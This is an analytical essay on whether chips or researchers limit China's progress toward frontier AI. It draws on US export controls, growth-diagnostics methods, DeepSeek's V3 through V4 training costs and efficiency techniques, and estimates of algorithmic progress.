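# Whether researchers or compute is the binding constraint on a rival state's frontier AI

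## What would make researchers or compute the binding constraint?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's progress towards such models by restricting the sale of advanced chips. A state can also try to hold back a rival by denying it expertise, which in practice mostly means the people who know how to build the models or make the chips.

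A government with limited means has to divide its effort between chips and researchers. It can restrict access to chips, which takes licensing officers, inspections and the cooperation of allies whose firms make chipmaking equipment. It can also limit whom researchers may work for, or attract them with visas, salaries and laboratories they want to stay in. If it tries to control both chips and researchers, it will probably do each less well. Effort spent on a resource the rival has in plenty causes little delay, so the best choice depends largely on which of the two the rival is short of. China is the main case here because nearly all the evidence comes from it.

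### What frontier AI consumes

A company that builds a frontier model needs chips, researchers, data and money, and money buys the other three. Where an export ban works, it stops the company from using its money to buy chips.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI. Analysts count it in operations or, more loosely, in chips, usually the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs. It has three uses:

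- Research compute goes on experiments. A team that cannot decide whether to feed a model more textbooks or more computer code trains several small models on each mixture and compares them.
- Training compute goes on the one long run that produces the finished model. The run behind GPT-4, the model that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs, according to Barath Harithas in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.
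- Inference compute goes on running the finished model for its users, as when someone asks a chatbot to shorten a letter.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. Much of the rest goes to running experiments and serving users. Experiments require both researchers and compute, because a researcher cannot find out whether an idea works without chips to test it on.

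Chips and expertise also differ in how easily they can be shared. A chip can be used in only one data centre at a time, while knowledge is what economists call non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, trace the idea's place in growth theory to a 1986 model by Paul Romer. A government can therefore count the chips it has kept from a rival, but it cannot withhold a method that somebody has already published. A policy aimed at people can at best hold back the know-how that written work does not convey.

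### The chip controls of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department banned the sale to China of Nvidia's H100, then among the best AI chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the same package forced American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research to pull their service engineers out of China's advanced chip lines, so even the first round of controls included a measure aimed at people. Nvidia then modified its chips slightly to meet the limits and sold them as the A800 and H800. By Harithas's count for CSIS, about 790,000 of these went to China before the Department banned them too in October 2023. On 2 December 2024 the Department added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to the controls. It also claimed authority over chipmaking tools made anywhere in the world if they contain even one American chip. A weaker Nvidia chip,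 the H20, continued to reach China legally into 2025.

### Binding is not the same as important

The term "binding constraint", as used here, comes from development economics. Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco wanted a way to identify which of a poor country's many problems it should fix first. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most, because its scarcity limits what the other inputs can produce.

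An important factor is binding only if its supply is low and demand for it is strong. *Constraints Analysis*, from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, the American aid agency that uses the method to choose its projects, gives the example of a country where firms borrow very little. Credit may be scarce, or firms may not want loans because bad roads or a hostile business climate leave them nothing worth investing in. In the second case, subsidised credit does no good.

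Skill levels can mislead in the same way. Santos and Hani compare Ghana, where years of schooling rose greatly after 1970 while income per head stagnated, with Thailand, which added less schooling but boomed. They conclude that skills are the binding constraint only when they are scarcer than the other inputs they are used with, so looking at skills alone can't show whether they are the constraint.

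A small invented example shows what this implies for AI. Take a lab with 100 researchers, each able to prepare two experiments a month, and enough chips to run 50. Then

experiments per month = min(2 × researchers, chip capacity) = min(200, 50) = 50.

Adding ten researchers leaves the number of experiments at 50, but adding chips for ten more experiments raises it to 60. Chips are therefore the binding constraint, even though the work would stop if either input fell to zero.

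If a rival government lures away 60 of the lab's 100 researchers, the remaining 40 can still prepare 80 experiments, so the lab still runs 50. Output starts to fall only when fewer than 25 researchers are left, whereas losing even one chip reduces it. A government can therefore make almost any necessary input bind by taking away enough of it, but it needs to know how much slack it would have to remove first.

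The example is too simple in at least two ways. Researchers are not interchangeable, and the few who leave may be the ones whose ideas were worth testing. Researchers can also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If one of them finds a way to run each experiment on half the chips, the lab can run 100 a month with no new hardware. Economists call the ease of substituting one input for another the elasticity of substitution, and much of the disagreement about China is over how large it is.

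Which constraint binds also depends on the rival's goal. To match the leader's best model, it needs a great many chips in one place for one project. Harithas argued for CSIS that the important question is whether China can concentrate enough of its chits for at least one lab to keep up, and he considered national totals irrelevant. He estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but judged that China could already assemble the roughly 100,000 chips that the largest American training cluster then used.

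Following closely takes fewer resources than leading, because the follower knows which approach works. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. About four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field at the time, released a comparable model and published its methods.

A country's total compute does matter for serving many users. RAND compares compute to factory equipment, because a firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product but cannot make many products at once or supply a large market. RAND's chart shows the United States with 77 percent of compute capacity and China with 12 percent, which is closer to six to one than to the ten to one in its text. Both ratios are well above Harithas's three to one, partly because he counted chips and American chips are on average more powerful. A country could therefore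 have enough compute to build one excellent model but too little to run AI across its economy.

The answer also changes over time. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of GPUs by 2030 if training runs keep growing as they have, and at that scale, concentrating a country's GPUs on one model may no longer be enough. The answer differs between countries too. Unlike China, a state with large data centres but hardly anyone who has trained a big model would be limited by researchers rather than compute.

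### Four tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) proposes four signs that an analyst can check to see whether an input is the binding constraint. The signs were not designed for AI, but they apply to it with little adjustment.

| Sign | If chips bind | If researchers bind |
|---|---|---|
| The input is expensive | Chinese buyers pay far more than the ordinary price for controlled chips | Labs pay large premiums for people who have trained frontier models |
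| Output moves when its supply moves | Progress slows after a ban and picks up after a delivery | A lab gains ground when experienced people join and loses it when they leave |
| People bear costs and risks to get round the shortage | Smuggling, stockpiling, renting computing power abroad | Poaching, expensive training schemes, software that does research tasks |
| Those who need the input least do best | Labs with frugal methods thrive while heavy users of compute stall | Small teams with a lot of hardware thrive while projects that need many experts never start |

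Chip prices and engineers' salaries can both mislead an analyst about which input is scarce. An export ban removes the ordinary market for chips, so the relevant price is that of a smuggled or rented chip, and black-market sellers do not publish their prices. Salaries are easier to observe but harder to interpret, because a chip shortage can raise them. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to do the work of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, with more engineering difficulty in spreading the work across them. A Chinese lab in that position will bid hard for engineers who can get more out of weak chips. An analyst who looked only at wages would wrongly conclude that the lab was constrained by a shortage of researchers rather than compute.

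The second sign works better for chips than for researchers. Chip rules change on a known date, so one can at least look at what happened afterwards. A workforce changes over years, and MCC warns that such slow-moving factors are hard to match with changes in output. A weak correlation for researchers is therefore less informative than a weak correlation for chips would be.

For chips, efforts to get around a shortage are probably the most visible of the four. According to RAND, Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Chinese firms stockpiled several years' worth of high-bandwidth memory after word of the coming ban leaked. Firms would be unlikely to go to such lengths if they already had enough. This doesn't show that researchers are plentiful, because a company that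 trains its own people when it can't hire them leaves much less evidence than a smuggler does.

The best-known illustration of the fourth sign is Hausmann's own. Of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, many are camels and almost none are hippos, so an observer can infer that water is the scarce resource. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn reports that Rodrik used this example to warn that asking successful firms about their main problem is like interviewing camels, and their answers may be misleading. Hahn was not convinced, and replied that a camel lives in a desert and would surely still worry about water.

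DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's primary constraint, according to The Wire China. DeepSeek is famous for needing few chips, so on Hahn's reasoning his complaint is some evidence that compute is scarce, though it is one man's word. A frugal lab's success in China is roughly what one would expect if compute were scarce there, provided that labs that need more compute are doing badly. Such success does not prove that compute is plentiful.

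MCC calls a constraint binding only when the evidence from the tests is clear and consistent, and it usually identifies two or three binding constraints for a country. Chips and researchers could therefore both be binding under this method.

### Who holds which view

The best-known advocates of the view that compute is the binding constraint are Gregory Allen and Lennart Heim. Allen calls for much stricter enforcement of the chip controls in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, but WorldECR (2025) quotes him as saying that a lead of more than a year or two is unrealistic even with stricter enforcement. Heim argues in the RAND commentary that total compute determines how many frontier labs a country can support and how widely it can use AI, even if a rival matches its best model.

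Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and say in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that American policy neglects talent. It concentrates on compute and export controls, they say, when the harder task is to win the competition for people. They recommend attracting and keeping researchers, which is different from denying them to China.

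A third view is that limited access to chips makes developers more efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the week DeepSeek's success shook the stock market, argues that the controls may be speeding China up, because engineers who cannot buy more chips learn to do more with the ones they have. Rhodium Group looked at the same models and saw better methods as a complement to compute, because developers outside China would also adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use them to build bigger models on the chips they already had.

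## What did DeepSeek's models show about working with fewer chips?

Brookings and Rhodium were arguing about two DeepSeek models. V3, a general-purpose chatbot model, came out in December 2024. R1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day, according to CSIS. Much of the alarm was about how little V3 reportedly cost to train. DeepSeek put the figure at $5.576 million, while estimates for GPT-4 run from $50 million to $100 million, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models.

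### The 5.576 million dollars

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the training cost by multiplying the total chip-hours by an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
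| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, according to Fortune (2026). Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster, so pre-training lasted about 54 days.

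The multiplication is right, but it covers a single training run. DeepSeek warns that the total leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Heim and Huang, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, add that it omits staff time, data acquisition and infrastructure setup. The total also excludes the price of the chips, because DeepSeek priced the run as if it had rented its own cluster. The engineers never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint during the final run, so any failed runs came earlier, in the research that DeepSeek didn't count.

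The figure also excludes the compute used to train R1, which is the same size as V3. *LLMs4All* describes two main steps in R1's training. DeepSeek first gave the model a curated set of worked solutions. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a group of answers to one question, a scoring rule grades them, and training reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. V3 benefited from some of this uncounted compute, because DeepSeek used the outputs of a model in the R1 series to teach V3 to reason. That probably helps to explain how V3's post-training could cost only 10,000 dollars.

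The most detailed estimate of DeepSeek's total hardware comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy that relies on anonymous industry sources. According to CSIS's account of the estimate, DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 A100s from the previous generation. If those counts are right, the V3 run occupied about 4 percent of the newer chips for two months. SemiAnalysis put the two companies' spending on servers at $1.63 billion, nearly 300 times the price of the V3 run. Heim and Huang write of a cluster of 50,000 H800s, which may be the same total with the chip types combined. The A100s are better documented, since the Financial Times reported that High-Flyer already had more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022, before any controls existed.

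Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom CSIS quotes, thinks the final training run is a good measure of how efficiently a lab uses its chips but a bad measure of what a model costs. The difference is large for a rival state. A lab that already has DeepSeek's published methods could perhaps repeat V3 with about $5.6 million of computing, but a lab that had to discover those methods would also need chips for all the failed experiments.

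### How the savings worked

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to the eight that it scores as most suitable. A shared part of the layer also processes every token. This design lets V3 store as much as an ordinary model of its size while doing about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic per token.

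Such a router can send most of the work to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score in the router. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for experts with too much work and raised it for those with too little.

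DeepSeek also reduced the amount of memory V3 needs to generate text. A language model uses all the earlier tokens each time it adds a new one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which can fill a chip's memory in a long conversation. V3 compresses each token's keys and values into one much shorter list, stores that list with a small amount of data recording the token's position, and expands it when needed. This helps mainly when the finished model is serving users.

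A third saving came from lower-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But eight bits cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can cause the values scaled with it to be rounded to almost zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up long sums, which in one test led to errors of nearly 2 percent. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 entries. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) stayed within 0.25 percent of the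 loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

The last saving was in scheduling. DeepSeek's machines held eight chips each. Data moved at 160 gigabytes per second between chips in the same machine, but at only 50 between machines. V3's experts are spread across many machines, so tokens have to be sent to them and back, and DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the computing. A chip that did the two in turn would spend half its time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches of data into the chain of chips from both ends and interleaves them, so that a chip can work on one batch while another is in transit. DeepSeek also set aside part of each chip to handle communication and limited each token to four machines.

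### Which savings answered the limits of the H800?

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of links to other chips. According to CSIS, officials had not realised how quickly Nvidia could adapt a chip to break only one of them. The H800 kept nearly all its processing power but had slower links, so only DeepSeek's methods for reducing traffic between chips can be a response to the controls.

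The clearest example is that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which many labs use to split each calculation across several chips. The technique needs constant traffic over the links inside a machine, and Nvidia had slowed those links down. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to do without it. Ben Thompson, an industry analyst whom CSIS cites, saw such design choices as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s, as it claimed.

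DualPipe is less clearly a response to the limits of DeepSeek's chips. The slowest link whose delays it hides is the network between machines, which is not part of the chip, so an American lab with H100s also has to send data over one. DeepSeek's engineers say the method saves time even when there is little traffic.

The other savings would have been worthwhile on almost any recent chip. The mixture-of-experts design adds to the traffic between chips, so an engineer worried only about slow links would be unlikely to have chosen it. Most of the cost reduction probably came from methods that every lab wanted, regardless of export controls.

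### Did the controls fail, or backfire?

According to Brookings, DeepSeek's cost figures, if accurate, are evidence that scarcity fosters innovation. The figures are probably accurate for the one run they describe, and CSIS reports that researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results. It is much harder to show that the export controls caused the savings.

DeepSeek bought the H800 chips for V3 before the controls properly applied to them. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood by December 2022 that the H800 defeated the purpose of the rules, but it let sales continue for another ten months. While the sales were legal, there was practically no large-scale smuggling because the legal chips were good enough. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, concludes that V3 exposed a gap in the early rules and tells us little about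 rules without that gap.

Lin and Heim add that if export controls had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. At their ratio of 6.7 to 1, training V3 in the same two months would have taken roughly 13,700 H20s. That would have been a heavy burden, but DeepSeek later had 30,000 of them, if SemiAnalysis is right. Better controls might therefore have delayed V3 without preventing it.

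V3's saving was close to what the long-run trend would predict, so export controls aren't needed to explain it. RAND estimates that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, the two together would cut costs by a factor of about 11. A model as good as GPT-4 should therefore have cost between $4 million and $9 million to train by late 2024, and V3 cost $5.6 million. The estimate of GPT-4's cost is rough, and V3 was better than the original GPT-4 (DeepSeek's tests put it level with GPT-4o, a later version), so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend.

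DeepSeek's background also suggests that its skill at using chips efficiently didn't come only from having fewer of them. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, made its money in algorithmic trading, where firms compete to cut billionths of a second from a transaction and spend heavily on tuning their data centres. It was doing this well before the US restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Leading American labs, which have plenty of H100s, told CSIS that they also recruit engineers from high-frequency trading.

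RAND also argues that if having less compute drove innovation, poorly equipped startups would lead the field instead of companies that have put more than $500 million into chips. This argument seems weaker to me than the rest of the case, since startups are usually short of money and staff as well.

The Brookings view holds only in a narrower form. Slow links between chips did push DeepSeek into some clever engineering, which other labs could copy. But finding such methods takes experiments. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek learned to use few chips by starting out with many, since engineers discover what they can leave out through trial and error on a large cluster.

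### What Liang Wenfeng said

Liang named the chip embargo as DeepSeek's main constraint and ruled out money. Heim and Huang quote him as saying, "Our problem has never been funding." They also quote his estimate that his side needed about twice the computing power to get the same results as its competitors, and that learning less from the same data doubled that requirement, to about four times as much.

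Heim and Huang present this as a fourfold disadvantage in compute, but in the words they quote, Liang is describing inefficiency. A lab with weaker methods needs more chips to reach the same point, so part of the compute shortage he described was a lack of know-how, which researchers can supply. The work behind V3's savings is the kind that closes such a gap. The embargo then limits how far a lab can go once its methods are as good as anyone's.

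His remark about money has held up less well. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, drawing on the Chinese news site 36Kr, reports that DeepSeek opened to outside investors in April 2026. Insiders said it needed funds to train larger models and to keep and recruit staff. It had also put off work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash.

### V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek's engineers have since been more specific about how the shortage of compute limits their models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports that the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) appeared to be widening. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributes this to "fewer total training FLOPs", or arithmetic operations. It planned to use more compute in pre-training. This explanation fits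 what Liang had said, but it is the company's own judgment, not an experimental result, and a lab may find it more comfortable to blame its hardware than its researchers.

DeepSeek also began using a larger share of its compute for post-training. V3's post-training took less than 0.2 percent as many chip-hours as its pre-training, while for V3.2 the figure was above 10 percent. The engineers saw reasoning improve steadily as they used more compute there, and they thought that still more would bring further gains.

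V3.2 also shows that a lab can match a rival's score but need far more tokens to do it, and every token takes compute to produce. DeepSeek made an experimental version, Speciale, that could reason at greater length. Speciale earned a rating of 2701 on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, almost the same as the 2708 of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, but it generated about 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek trained the official V3.2 to be briefer to keep costs and waiting times down, and that version's rating was 2386.

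The same model, V3.2, also reduced the computation needed for attention, a typical kind of saving for DeepSeek. It runs a scan that takes little computation over all earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 that seem most relevant. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in sixty.

With V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026, the company carried out its plan to train on more compute. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and learned from 33 trillion tokens. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to active parameters times tokens, so

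V4-Pro ÷ V3 ≈ (49 × 33) ÷ (37 × 14.8) ≈ 3.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro closed much of the knowledge gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro but was still behind. This would be expected if a lack of training compute had caused the gap, but the evidence is weak because DeepSeek changed the data and the design at the same time.

DeepSeek's engineers estimate that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months on reasoning tests. ChinaTalk thought it felt further behind. Early in 2025, CSIS had judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, a lag of roughly half a year. These rough estimates suggest that DeepSeek kept pace without catching up in the fifteen months after R1. It did so using about three times as much training compute and several new efficiency methods. With a million tokens of context, for instance, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic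 per token that V3.2 would need, and 10 percent of the memory for keys and values.

### The move to Huawei chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious alternative when Nvidia's are hard to get. DeepSeek did not use them to train V3, which RAND attributed to the smaller supply, lower quality and poorer software of Chinese chips, but it later tried to switch. Insiders told 36Kr, in an account translated by ChinaTalk, that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend, and partly because of changes in how the company made decisions. In mid-2025, DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure while adapting to the new chips. ChinaTalk believes that the switch probably caused the failure and delayed DeepSeek by months, and that DeepSeek, as a national champion, was under more pressure than other Chinese labs to prove that domestic chips were good enough.

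If this account is right, the chip shortage also took up researchers' time, because engineers who might have been improving the model were getting it to run on different hardware instead.

V4 seems to have been trained on Nvidia chips in the end, though ChinaTalk states this flatly in one place and with a "probably" in another. DeepSeek did make progress toward running the finished model on other chips. It wrote much of V4's low-level code in TileLang, a programming language less tied to Nvidia than the usual one, and Huawei confirmed on 24 April 2026 that its Ascend clusters would support the model.

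DeepSeek also took the trick of hiding slow links further. V4's experts work in waves, so that a chip computes on one wave while the data for the next is arriving. In *DeepSeek-V4* the engineers work out how fast the links have to be. Each time a token goes to an expert, the chip performs 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the width of the token's representation and *d* the width of the expert. If *C* is the chip's computing speed and *B* the speed of its links, the traffic stays hidden as long as

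*C* ÷ *B* ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte.

A link speed of one gigabyte per second is then enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and links faster than that add little. DeepSeek tested the scheme on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and ordinary workloads ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as on strong versions without it. An export rule that limits only link speed will hold back a lab with this software less than the rule's drafters intended.

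Better software could not make up for the missing chips, however. In a footnote to the V4 announcement, which ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could serve, and that it expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume in the second half of 2026. Heim and Huang had predicted this kind of shortage in January 2025, reasoning that AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on serving users. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the new chips in 2026, according to a Reuters report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk estimates that this equals about one week of American chip production after adjusting for quality.

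## Do gains in algorithmic efficiency make up for a shortage of compute?

DeepSeek's techniques saved several different things, among them arithmetic, memory and the time that chips spent waiting for data. To compare such savings with a shipment of chips, researchers convert them into one number, the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the benefit of a better method. If the old method needs C₀ operations to reach a given performance and the new one needs C₁, then

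compute-equivalent gain = C₀ ÷ C₁.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain from rotary position embeddings, which mark each token's position in a text. A 65-million-parameter model using them did about as well on language tests as an older 110-million-parameter model after the same number of training steps. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times steps, so the gain is 110 ÷ 65, or about 1.7. A lab that adopts the method can do with 10 chips what used to take 17. Analysts call a lab's real compute multiplied by the gain from its methods its effective compute.

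### A rival with a tenth of the compute

Suppose that a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, that methods improve threefold a year, and that both sides use the same methods. The rival reaches the leader's present level once better methods have multiplied its effective compute by ten:

3ᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

The leader's effective compute also rises tenfold in those 2.1 years, even if it buys no chips, so the ratio between the two does not change. In practice, the leader does buy chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, or 29-fold over 2.1 years. If the rival's chip supply has not grown, the leader now has about 290 times the rival's effective compute. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the rival needs another 5.2 years to reach the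 leader's current level.

If the rival's compute also grows fivefold a year, however, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it trails by ln 10 ÷ ln 15 years, or about ten months, for as long as both trends last. A chip supply that stops growing would therefore delay the rival much more than a constant tenfold disadvantage in chips.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so whoever has the biggest budget gets to new capabilities first. For example, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in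 2021. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall and better methods for the rest. By 2021 almost anyone could afford such a classifier, but the large companies were already spending their money on better systems.

Whether efficiency makes up for missing chips depends on the goal of the government restricting them. If it wants to keep a rival from gaining a particular capability, such as finding security holes in software, better methods will eventually give the rival that capability, and chip controls delay this. If it wants to stay ahead, better methods help it at least as much as they help the rival.

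Pilz and colleagues describe one case in which the follower catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader can hardly improve and everyone else draws level. Frontier AI as a whole doesn't seem close to such a ceiling, though some of its uses may be. In a contest such as financial trading, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal, so the leader may keep winning even when the two sides' models are almost equal. These arguments rest on a simple model whose curves Pilz and colleagues drew for illustration. How long the controls delay a rival depends on how fast methods actually improve.

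### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold rate describes past progress. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months (plausible range 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people often round to three. It is close to the eight-month halving that RAND used to put V3's cost in context. The data end before reasoning models appeared.

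Ho has since become much less sure of such figures. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's essay for the research institute Epoch AI, collects estimates for pre-training whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The main problem is a lack of data, since companies rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks go out of date within a few years. Ho's own modelling also assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho nevertheless guesses that progress is now faster than the old figure, at about tenfold a year including post-training. Ho puts an 80 percent chance on the rate being between twofold and fiftyfold.

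Other recent work gives lower estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the gains from experiments on individual methods and got about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using a published recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and measured 1.57-fold a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and got 2.5-fold a year. One of the four is for the compute needed to run a finished model, not to train it. Judging by prices, this fell about 3.2-fold a year for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

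| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time for a rival with a tenth of the compute to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues in 2024 | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Ho's later guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1 year (0.6 to 3.3) |

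The times in the last column assume that the rival's chip supply is frozen and that it learns of every improvement immediately. The rates are not strictly comparable, because only some include gains from better training data or post-training. Direct measurements of the effect on performance also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and finds that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale, with a median of about 0.4. The two years in the worked example are a reasonable middle guess, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

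### What it takes to discover a better method

All these rates depend on researchers continuing to find improvements, which requires experiments. If a chip shortage also stopped a country's researchers from running those experiments, the controls would slow its algorithmic progress as well as limit its compute.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found little evidence that algorithmic innovation requires large amounts of compute. He listed 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best-documented open-weight models. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to work out the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The same was true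 of a cap of eight H100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of a slightly weaker type.

Nine of the 36 took almost no computation to develop, usually because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but required equipment about as fast as 50 H100s.

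Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough chips for it. His count probably understates how much compute research takes. Published papers leave out the experiments that failed, and often the later, larger runs that showed a method still worked at scale. If a team tries twenty ideas for each one it publishes, it could use many times the compute that the paper reports. Barnett acknowledges both gaps, and that he had to leave out post-training and the unpublished work of closed labs such as OpenAI. But he adds that researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it, by running smaller tests and stopping the bad ones earlier.

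Algorithmic innovations are also becoming more expensive to discover. Among those that took a measurable amount of computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent range 1.9 to 3.4), while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend holds, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. At the speed of the V3 run, that many operations would occupy DeepSeek's 2,048 chips for about 16 days. A company of that size could still run such a project, but its cluster could complete only about 22 a year, including failures, if it did nothing else. A university group probably couldn't afford one.

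### Who gains most from a better method?

Ho's 2024 estimate implies that better methods made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to measure how much more compute it then needed. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. Together with the move to the Transformer itself, the components improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

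Their explanation is that the biggest improvements help more when there is more compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that read a text one token after another, at a range of small sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated both trends to the compute of a large 2023 model and estimated that the Transformer would need 352 times less.

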